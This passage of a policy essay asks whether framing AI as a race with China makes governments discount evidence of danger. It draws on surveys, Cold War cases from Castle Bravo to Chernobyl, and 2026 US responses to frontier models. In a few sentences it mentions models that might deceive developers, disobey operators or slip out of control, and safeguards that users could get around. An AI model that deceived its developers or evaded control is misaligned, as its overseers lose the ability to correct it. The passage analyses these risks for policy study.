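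Even a clear pattern of resistance would leave the cause uncertain. An administration that opposed regulation on principle, or listened mainly to AI companies, would also reject evidence that calls for rules. To attribute the resistance to securitization, a researcher would have to show that it grew as talk of survival grew, or that the same government was more open to evidence about technologies in which it saw no rival. The researcher would also have to check whether officials disbelieved the evidence or believed it but thought other concerns mattered more. Earlier arms races and the warnings of 2026 allow such comparisons.

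### Whether the public accepts the race framing

The best-known experiment on messages about the race comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* sets out the design. Everyone read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

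- a nationalist one, in which a senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- one about the risks of an arms race, in which Elon Musk warned that it could lead to a catastrophic war
- one about common humanity, with the same warning and a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Participants then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

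Neither the nationalist article nor the one about humanity noticeably changed either answer. Only the article about the risks of an arms race had a clear effect. According to the chapter, it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but GovAI's *Executive summary* describes the same effect as a slight decrease, so it was probably smaller than the percentage suggests.

The weak effect of the nationalist article is only limited evidence against the power of the race framing. The control group had already read about an arms race, so the experiment tested whether a stronger version of the framing made a difference. People may also have heard the argument so often that one more article could not change their minds.

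On average, participants weakly agreed with both the statement about racing and the one about cooperating. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of only −0.05 between the answers. After the article on the risks of a race, it was −0.12, still very weak. Many Americans apparently wanted both a strong military and common safety standards, which the usual argument about China presents as incompatible.

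Newer evidence comes mostly from polls. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. Overall, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22 percent called it not too important or not important at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes broader support. RAND asked its panel to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10 and concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. Some of the difference may come from the numerical scale, which makes it easy to call something fairly important.

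People usually choose AI safety when pollsters make them pick between it and staying ahead of China. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which more people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. That poll is weaker evidence because a coalition of artists who want AI rules paid for it, and because respondents considered the two goals separately, so their answers don't show which one they would give up.

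A majority of the public chose stricter rules, and not because they thought the American lead was secure. Americans in the Pew Research Center survey were three times as likely to say that China was ahead in AI as to say that the United States was, although many were unsure. China was months behind in CAISI's tests, so much of the public overestimates Chinese progress, which ought to make the race framing more persuasive to them.

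The largest of these studies did not mention China as a rival. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. Each participant compared pairs of imaginary policies that differed in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Researchers can infer people's priorities from these comparisons without asking about them directly.

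On average, people chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest. People in China also leaned toward safety, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People in these two leading AI powers were less keen on international rules than people in most other countries. The Chinese preferred national rules, and the Americans had no clear preference. This fits Sears's expectation that rivals will find it hard to act together.

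The survey also covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three, which suggests that military uses did not make people set safety aside. It was weaker among people with high incomes, good education and managerial or professional jobs. Officials mostly come from this group, so the wider public may be a poor guide to the audience that matters most. A president can act on the race framing with the support of advisers and Congress, much as Blair went to war with the support of Parliament.

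Zhang and Dafoe asked people what policy they wanted, and so did the pollsters who had them weigh safety against speed. The answers suggest that the race framing has not persuaded most Americans to give up safety rules. None of these studies measured whether a message about China makes people think AI is less dangerous.

Messages on other subjects can change beliefs and priorities together. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 people in the United States positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. But those messages were about what AI does, which gave people a reason to change their minds, while a message about China contains no information about whether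 an American model is safe.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI riskier had a stronger preference for safety. So if a race message lowered people's estimate of the danger, it might also weaken their support for rules. To test whether it lowers that estimate, an experimenter could show two groups the same safety test result, tell only one group that China was close behind, and ask both how dangerous the model was.

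## How states treated evidence of danger in earlier security contests

Cold War archives show some of what officials did with secret evidence that their own side's programme was dangerous, which surveys of public opinion about a race cannot show. They allow a rough test of whether security contests make officials resist evidence of danger in general, resist it selectively, or become more alert to it.

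### Fallout from the Castle Bravo test

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. The blast sucked up coral, which fell as radioactive ash on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon.

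The task force running the Bravo test had some warning of the danger. *The Bravo Accident* recounts that by midnight, light and variable winds had raised the chance that fallout would land in the wrong place. Forecasters downgraded the outlook to unfavourable, and the task force moved its ships another 50 miles out to sea. It fired the bomb in the morning without evacuating the islanders.

Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited island, lay 105 nautical miles from the explosion. *Effect of Acute Fallout Radiation on a Marshall Island Population* estimates that the 64 people there received 175 roentgens of radiation before they were evacuated about two days later. The 23 fishermen received about 290. The government's limit for its own nuclear workers was 3.9 roentgens, so the islanders received about 45 times that limit and the fishermen about 74 times.

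The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both made American nuclear weapons and told the public how dangerous they were. It did not volunteer the news about the Bravo test. Four days after the test, the AEC's head of information sent a memo proposing a statement to use if reporters asked (Salisbury, 1954, *Draft AEC-DOD Statement*). On March 11 the AEC announced that it had moved 236 islanders and 28 Americans as a planned precaution, that nobody had burns and that all were reported well. Burns from fallout on the skin can take two weeks to appear, so the claim that nobody had burns may have been true that day. Many of the islanders later developed burns, and some lost their hair in patches.

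At the end of March the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, held a press conference that the National Security Archive calls generally misleading. He claimed that the fishing boat was inside the danger area the navy had marked out, but it was 14 miles outside. The area was meant to keep enemy nations from learning about the test, not to protect health.

The AEC's specialists were more worried in private. Merrill Eisenbud, its first health and safety chief, went to Japan and reported in April that an early estimate of the fishermen's dose might be too low by a factor of 2, 10 or even 100. In May, the AEC's medical division concluded from blood and urine samples that it would be unwise to assume the whole crew would recover. The government shared this with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, but asked it to keep the report quiet because publicity would have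 "unfavorable repercussions". One fisherman died that September of liver disease that radiation may have made worse.

The evidence about the islanders is more mixed. They petitioned the United Nations in April to end the tests, and American officials prepared a reply that said there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health. Military doctors wrote nearly the same thing in internal records, so the officials may have believed it. That would make this a case of discounting the danger rather than lying about it.

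In 2010, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from American tests might account for about 170 cancers, or 1.6 percent of all cancers among people who lived in the Marshall Islands between 1948 and 1970. On Rongelap the share was 55 percent, according to the Nuclear Museum. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, examined 3,709 islanders born before the Bravo test and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers, some of which would presumably have occurred anyway.

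Rivalry with the Soviet Union affected the American response in several ways. Officials refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, because its composition could help an enemy work out how the bomb was built. The secret was real, but the doctors needed the information to treat their patients. American diplomats tried to discredit the fishermen by asking whether they listened to Communist radio or had Communist relatives, but found nothing. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised against it. They argued that Moscow could break the agreement and "neutralize" the American advantage in weapons technology. They treated this risk as outweighing the danger from fallout, since their argument did not depend on the fallout being harmless.

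The AEC continued to look for evidence of danger, however, through Project Sunshine, which began in 1953 and measured radioactive strontium in soil, food and human bones from around the world. The agency kept the project secret at first, so officials learned about the danger before the people who were exposed to it. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, an account of the Joint Committee's work, also mentions an attempt to suppress information that pointed to somewhat greater hazards from fallout.

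### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

Nine years after Bravo, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The National Security Archive credits Bravo with helping to start the movement that "ultimately led" to the treaty. That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the treaty took nine years.

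Evidence that nuclear testing was harmful grew steadily, but it did not determine policy by itself. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and found that levels of radioactive strontium in them had risen with the tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. Atmospheric testing over the next 16 months was among the heaviest in history.

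In October 1961, Kennedy's administration publicly urged the Soviet Union to cancel a planned 50-megaton test because of the fallout it would add. The bomb turned out to produce relatively little fallout for its size, because its fireball never touched the ground. In April 1962, the United States began a large series of atmospheric tests. American officials thus objected to fallout from a Soviet test before they accepted fallout as a reason to stop their own.

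The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a strong reason to reduce tension. Negotiators had been unable to agree on how to detect secret underground tests. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. They resolved this by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere without sending inspectors, and could go on developing weapons below ground. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground testing. The United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after signing.

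Fallout evidence therefore explains the form of the treaty better than its timing. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed underground tests, which mostly did not. When Kennedy presented it to the public, he named relief from fallout as one of four benefits, along with lower tension, a slower spread of nuclear weapons and limits on the arms race. In terms of the earlier example of the delayed model, the danger had been known for years, but underground testing made it much less likely that either side would lose its position by taking a precaution. Public pressure also mattered. Anyone with a laboratory could measure strontium in a tooth, so the scientists and parents who campaigned against testing could use evidence that the AEC did not control.

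### The RBMK reactor between Leningrad and Chernobyl

The RBMK, a Soviet type of nuclear power reactor, had two dangerous flaws. One involved the boiling water that cooled it, which also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going. When more of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and produce more steam.

The other flaw was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to shut it down. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. For the first few seconds, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase power in the lower part of the reactor. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

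*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how much Soviet engineers knew about the dangers of the RBMK, the reactor design used at Chernobyl. In November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK station, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The ministry responsible for the design set up a commission, whose members understood that the reactor's characteristics had contributed to the accident. The Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific adviser, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel, and the ministry did not tell those in charge of other RBMK stations the real cause.

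In 1983, tests at the Ignalina station in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's new fourth reactor revealed the fault in the control rods. The chief designer told the other stations about it and promised to limit how far operators could raise the rods, but nobody imposed the limit. Most of those involved apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. On April 26, 1986, almost exactly those conditions occurred at Chernobyl. An operator pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40 a.m., and three seconds later the instruments recorded a power surge. The IAEA advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive but could not be certain.

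Soviet engineers fitted a system that inserted emergency rods in 2.5 seconds, but only after the Chernobyl accident. They announced other fixes within six weeks. This suggests they already knew how to make the reactor safer but lacked the will or the orders to do it. Much of this account comes from a 1991 Soviet commission that worked for the nuclear regulator, which had a motive to blame the designers. But the commission also criticised the regulator, and the IAEA advisers shared many of the commission's concerns about the design.

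Some Chernobyl operators learned a rule drawn from Leningrad but not the reason for it. According to one operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the rules after 1975 required them to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. They thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly distributed. Nobody had told them that with too few rods the reactor's power could rise uncontrollably. On the night of the accident they were operating with the equivalent of about eight.

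Even Soviet leaders had incomplete information about reactor safety. The KGB sent the Party leadership a secret report on construction faults at Chernobyl in February 1979, according to the *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986). But the working notes in the CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) show members asking basic questions ten weeks after the explosion. The station's former director told them he had not known that "something similar" had happened near Leningrad. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, put most of the blame on the operators but also reported that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". He admitted that "we believed that the safety issue was resolved", because the Kurchatov Institute had published a study with that conclusion.

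At the Politburo session on Chernobyl, deputy minister Alexander Meshkov still insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Mikhail Gorbachev accused him of defending his professional pride. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), Gorbachev also complained that others had "gagged" Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's designer, after he questioned where the country was building its nuclear stations. The historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016), described an earlier case in which at least one official lost his job for drawing attention to the RBMK reactor's defects.

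In public, the government was less frank. At a meeting in Vienna that August, its experts described the accident in unusual detail and attributed it mainly to the operators' violations. They conceded that steam could increase the reactor's power (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, Los Angeles Times), but left out the fault in the rods. The delegation's leader, Valery Legasov, later told Soviet colleagues, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth." Shlyakhter and Wilson's *Chernobyl* adds that the delegation removed about six pages on contamination in Belorussia and Russia from its report, which the Soviet government classified at home after giving it to foreigners.

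The Soviet handling of the RBMK reactor is a clear case of a state resisting evidence about its own technology, but a poor test of whether rivalry was the cause. The RBMK came from the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons, and its design drew on reactors that made plutonium for bombs. The ministry's secrecy surely owed something to the Cold War. But other pressures would exist even in a country with no enemies. The regulator was part of the same ministry until 1984, so the people judging the reactor worked for the people who had designed it. The station director's pay depended on electricity output, and the designers had planned the shutdown system partly to avoid abrupt cuts in supply.

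Shlyakhter and Wilson blame secrecy for much of the Chernobyl disaster but think the habit was older than the Soviet Union. They recall that a British diplomat's complaint about Russian secrecy, written in the late seventeenth century, circulated in London in 1950, and visitors to Russia thought it described their own experience. Officials more often cited fear of panic than fear of spies to justify silence. When Wilson asked Legasov why the people of Kiev had heard nothing for days, Legasov replied that one should not confuse the public with something one does not yet understand.

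Foreign experts were also quick to accept the Soviet account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed its emphasis on human error while stressing how different their own reactors were. Although they had no reason to protect Soviet secrets, they had an interest in defending their own industry.

### Locks on American weapons in Europe

The United States responded very differently when it learned that it might lose control of its own nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s it placed thousands of them in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American law required the weapons to stay in American hands until then. In practice, allied aircraft stood ready on runways with American bombs attached, and sometimes a single young soldier guarded them.

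The Joint Committee discussed the problem with officials behind closed doors on February 2, 1960. Ramey recounts that a New York newspaper published a well-informed story the next morning and that Eisenhower had to discuss it that day. At the end of the year, committee members inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They reported that the system of custody was largely a fiction and worried about accidental explosions.

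The committee had asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into a technical solution. Agnew favoured a coded switch that blocked a weapon's arming circuits. Two people would each know half the code, so neither could use the weapon alone, and an ally who seized it could not set it off. After the inspection the committee recommended electronic devices of this kind to the president, according to the record of its session with General Lyman Lemnitzer (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy).

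Kennedy took the warning seriously. The National Security Archive reports that he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, held back further weapons from the allies until there were plans to fit the locks. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces, and asked for extra money for them (White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962)).

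This is strong evidence against the idea that states in a security contest generally resist evidence of danger. The danger came from America's own arsenal, and the president accepted a delay in deploying weapons even though the contest with Moscow was at its height. The episode is also consistent with the idea that such contests make states more alert to danger, because inspectors looked for weaknesses without waiting for a weapon to go missing. Some of the inspectors came from Congress, so their reports did not depend on the commanders whose arrangements they criticised.

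Officials worried that an ally might seize a nuclear weapon, or that someone might make what one official called "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Locks on the weapons reduced both dangers without removing any warheads, and they gave Washington more control over its allies. They seemed less attractive to commanders who thought they might slow a response to a Soviet attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, part of the military bypassed a precaution because it seemed to threaten speed.

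### Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. Both superpowers had advanced ones by then, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years. The government destroyed the entire stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research.

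Nixon acted on a review he had ordered soon after taking office. In his statement, reproduced in Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013), he said it was the first such review in over 15 years. Three administrations had therefore developed these weapons without a comprehensive review of whether the country needed them. Nixon's review allowed officials to consider the dangers and benefits together.

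The public reasons included the danger that the weapons would have unpredictable effects and might spread out of control. In private, according to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon argued more simply that if anyone used germs against the United States, he would reply with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also much cheaper to make than nuclear ones, so developing them further risked showing poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. According to a State Department history, the announcement was also meant to help win the Senate's approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. Domestic pressure had grown too, after thousands of sheep died near an Army site in Utah where the military had tested nerve gas in 1968.

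The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

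American restraint therefore did not produce Soviet restraint, and people who cite a rival to oppose precautions would have predicted this failure. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. The 1972 treaty had no inspections that could have shown him otherwise.

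After giving up biological weapons, the United States still had its nuclear deterrent and no longer risked an accident with its own biological weapons, so Soviet cheating did not make the decision a mistake. Nixon was willing to act alone because he thought the country would lose little even if Moscow cheated. His decision is good evidence that a state can give up a dangerous technology during a security contest, but only weak evidence that it would give up one it considered decisive.

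### Nuclear winter and uncertain science

In the cases so far, later evidence showed who had been right. The dispute over nuclear winter is harder to judge because the science was uncertain then and still is.

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* of what would happen if a nuclear war set cities on fire. Smoke would rise high into the atmosphere and block the sun. In many of their scenarios, inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius. An attacker could destroy its own harvests even if nobody fired back. Sagan had announced the findings in a popular magazine before the paper came out, and he argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The first calculations modeled the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the warmth of the oceans.

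Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model with both, and by 1986 they had found much milder cooling, which some called a "nuclear autumn". They still thought the damage to agriculture could be severe. Researchers continue to disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency paid for a National Research Council study of how nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. The study, published in 1985, found a clear possibility of severe effects, along with great uncertainty. In a report to Congress, the Defense Department accepted that the danger might be real and concluded that this strengthened the case for policies it already had, including deterrence and a planned missile shield.

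Officials may have been engaging in motivated reasoning, since they accepted the finding about nuclear winter and rejected only its unwelcome implication. But they had a serious argument that if nuclear winter makes war even worse, preventing war matters even more, and anyone who believes that large arsenals prevent war will want to keep them. The evidence about smoke could not settle whether deterrence worked. It would also be unfair to accuse officials of discounting the evidence because they waited for better models, since the better models of the 1980s did reduce the estimated effect.

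Soviet officials had the opposite incentive. They publicised nuclear winter abroad, where it embarrassed Ronald Reagan, and allowed their scientists to work with Americans on it, but the Soviet arsenal kept growing until about 1986. Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him, though leaders' recollections of their motives are weak evidence. A government can promote a warning because it hurts a rival and still ignore it at home, so public concern from officials does not show that a state takes the danger more seriously.

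### Why famous cases mislead

These cases cannot establish that states in security contests usually resist evidence of danger until a disaster forces them to act on it, because the cases are famous partly for their outcomes. Chernobyl is famous because a reactor exploded. If the designers had quietly replaced the control rods in 1984, few people outside the industry would have heard of the rods.

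A numerical example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose that governments face 100 dangers in secret military programmes and 100 in open civilian ones, and resist the evidence in 30 of each. Half of those cases become famous because they end in scandal or disaster. Historians hear of 5 percent of the dangers that governments handle well in the secret programmes, and 40 percent in the open ones.

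Historians would then know of 15 failures and 3.5 successes, on average, from the secret programmes, and would conclude that governments resisted evidence in 81 percent of those cases. They would know of 15 failures and 28 successes from the open programmes, and would estimate a rate of 35 percent. Security contests would appear to more than double the rate of resistance, even though they had no effect on it.

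Secrecy also hides failures, so the error could run the other way. If a government ignores a dangerous fault and is lucky enough to avoid an accident, the records may stay secret. Suppose secret programmes had 30 failures and 70 successes. If historians learned of 5 percent of each, they would correctly estimate a failure rate of 30 percent. If they learned of a smaller share of the failures than of the successes, secret programmes would look better than they were. Nobody can correct for this without knowing the real percentages, which probably differ by country. American archives have released far more than Russian ones, and much of the Soviet record became public only because the state collapsed.

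### Hazards without a rival

Governments also resist evidence when no foreign rival is involved. American oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery laboratory in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General called a conference, and a committee decided that there were no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from scientists paid by the companies that made and sold the additive. Robert Kehoe, the most influential of them, maintained that the lead in people's bodies was natural and harmless at ordinary levels.

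In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Americans carried far more lead than people would in a natural environment. The lead industry tried to discredit him, and he lost research contracts. The federal government began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s but did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996. That was 31 years after Patterson's finding, compared with nine years between Bravo and the test ban. Lead also improved fuel for military aircraft, so this case involved some security interests, but they do not explain why lead stayed in the fuel of family cars.

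The British government's response to "mad cow disease" resembled a milder form of the Soviet response to Chernobyl. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his young daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. His ministry was responsible for both farmers' prosperity and much of food safety. Six years later, the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. A public inquiry found that officials had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that they reassured people too much, though they had not deliberately lied.

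These examples share nearly all the factors that made the AEC and the Soviet ministry resist evidence, including an agency with two jobs, research controlled by interested parties and a fear of panic. It is therefore hard to blame securitization for the resistance at the AEC and the ministry, though it may have made the resistance worse. Patterson could publish his findings because no law made lead levels secret, but a Soviet engineer could not have published a paper about the rods.

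### What a better comparison would need

Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing which dangers to study before they knew how each turned out. They might start with every technical warning that reached the AEC in 1955, for example, and follow each for ten years. They would also need similar warnings that reached agencies without a foreign rival, matched by how strong the evidence was, who would suffer the harm and what a remedy would cost. For each warning, they would compare officials' private estimates with their public statements to see whether officials disbelieved the warning or decided to accept the risk.

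No such study is possible with the cases told here, but sorting them by what the remedy threatened is suggestive.

| Danger | What the obvious remedy threatened | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout, 1954 | The American lead in weapons | Played it down and kept testing |
| Fallout, 1963 | Little, since tests could move underground | Signed a treaty |
| Weak custody of weapons in Europe | Some speed in wartime | Halted deployments and ordered locks |
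| American biological weapons | Little, given nuclear deterrence | Destroyed the stockpile |
| Nuclear winter | The size of the nuclear arsenal | Paid for research and kept its policy |
| RBMK defects | Electricity output and the designers' reputation | Hid the faults and delayed repairs |
| Lead in petrol | Oil and chemical companies' profits | Left most research to the industry for decades |

What the government would have had to give up to address a danger predicts its response better than the presence of a rival does. The idea that rivalry makes governments resist all evidence of danger fits worst, because the American government acted on evidence against its own weapons in 1962 and 1969. The idea that rivalry makes governments more alert to danger fits the inspection of the sites in Europe but not the aftermath of the Bravo test. The idea that resistance is selective fits best, provided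 it means that officials resist evidence that supports giving up something they value in the contest and accept other evidence.

The AEC's treatment of fallout and the order to fit locks are the closest to a matched pair. Both involved American nuclear weapons, the same Soviet rival and the same congressional committee. The difference in treatment is what selective resistance predicts, because stopping tests in 1954 would have reduced the American lead and fitting locks would not. But fallout fell first on islanders who had no vote in the United States, whereas a stolen bomb in Europe could have started a war that killed Americans. The presidents also differed, with Eisenhower in office in the first case and Kennedy making the decision in the second. One pair of cases is not enough to determine how much of the difference was due to the race.

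## How Washington responded to the AI warnings of 2026

The historical cases are hard to compare because they involved different presidents, technologies and victims. In 2026, one American administration, facing one rival, had to respond to several kinds of AI danger within about eight months. Under general resistance, officials would have dismissed all the warnings. Under selective resistance, they would have acted on hacking and foreign theft but not on loss of control. Under greater alertness, they would have acted on all of them. The internal memos are not yet public, so officials' statements and actions are the best available evidence of what they believed.

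### Claude Mythos Preview and the June executive order

In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to break into computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

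Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, said the company had released the model internally about a month before the US government knew about it. At the time, the administration was in conflict with Anthropic over military uses of its technology.

Officials nevertheless took the model's hacking abilities seriously. By early June the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect sensitive American networks, was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, possibly with help from Anthropic staff working at the agency. Unlike most evidence of danger, such as signs that a model might disobey its operators, evidence that a model can hack also shows that it would make a good weapon, so a government competing with China has little reason to discount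 it.

Trump then signed an executive order that he had pulled at the last minute a week earlier. It set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models and gave the government early access to those with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer credits the order's revival to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross. David Sacks had led the attempts to block it. White House officials therefore disagreed about whether to look for danger, even though they all faced the same rival in China.

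Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in Trump's White House, called the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" and a mistake. He thought it prepared the way for licensing of AI models, and objected that the administration was classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary arrangement. Kasten considered the order's 30-day review period a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about powerful models that companies were already using internally. His question matters most for loss of control, which can happen before a model is released.

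The order does seem to give the government a way to look for danger, but it shares a weakness with the voluntary programme OpenAI proposed in 2025, because a company with a worrying model can stay out. By June OpenAI had changed its position and wanted CAISI, the government's testing centre, to carry out mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, though without the power to "approve or block deployments". Under that plan, the government would need some other legal power to act on any danger it found.

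Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted a more ambitious plan. Their 269-page Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its existing allocation. CAISI would license independent auditors to judge whether developers' precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. In exchange, the federal government would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models.

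Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, called the bill "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet" but doubted that it would pass. House Democrats did not want to hand Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Several AI safety groups also opposed it. China had little to do with this resistance, so the race does not explain every failure to act on AI danger.

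### The ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that the White House banned both models for a couple of weeks that month. It feared that people could get around the safeguards against hacking. The country had no AI safety law, so the government relied on export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners.

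The ban is the best evidence from 2026 against general resistance. During a declared race, the government stopped an American company from offering its most advanced models because of a fault in them. The ban also helps to answer whether selective resistance extends to every fault in a country's own systems or only to evidence that supports a delay, because officials accepted evidence of a fault and even accepted a delay.

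The delay was short, however. CAISI had put the best Chinese models it tested four to eight months behind American ones, so two weeks was 6 to 12 percent of the lead. The ban probably reduced the lead by less than that, since other American laboratories could carry on and nothing suggests that Anthropic had to stop its research. The ban therefore shows that the government would give up a little of the lead for safety, but not whether it would give up much more.

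The legal basis was export-control law, which is much easier to apply to a model that foreign hackers could misuse than to one that deceives its own developers inside a Californian laboratory, where nothing crosses a border. Even an official who took both dangers equally seriously would therefore have found it easier to act on the first. The administration is partly responsible for this gap, because Trump had revoked the order Biden had used to compel developers to share their test results.

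Securitization theory describes how claims about national security make exceptional measures possible. Using a trade law to pull a product for safety reasons comes close to this. But the measure restricted AI development, whereas most talk of the race with China in 2025 had served to free it from restrictions.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI and then made them public. He feared that models would soon gain abilities people could not control. He said developers were building a mind at or above the human level "without understanding what it wants, or thinks", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. He wanted international rules as well as self-regulation, and hoped the United States and China would agree to slow down together.

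Other insiders besides Coxon asked for this. Anthropic co-founder Clark describes in his newsletter a statement in which about 1,337 employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. The signatories included senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

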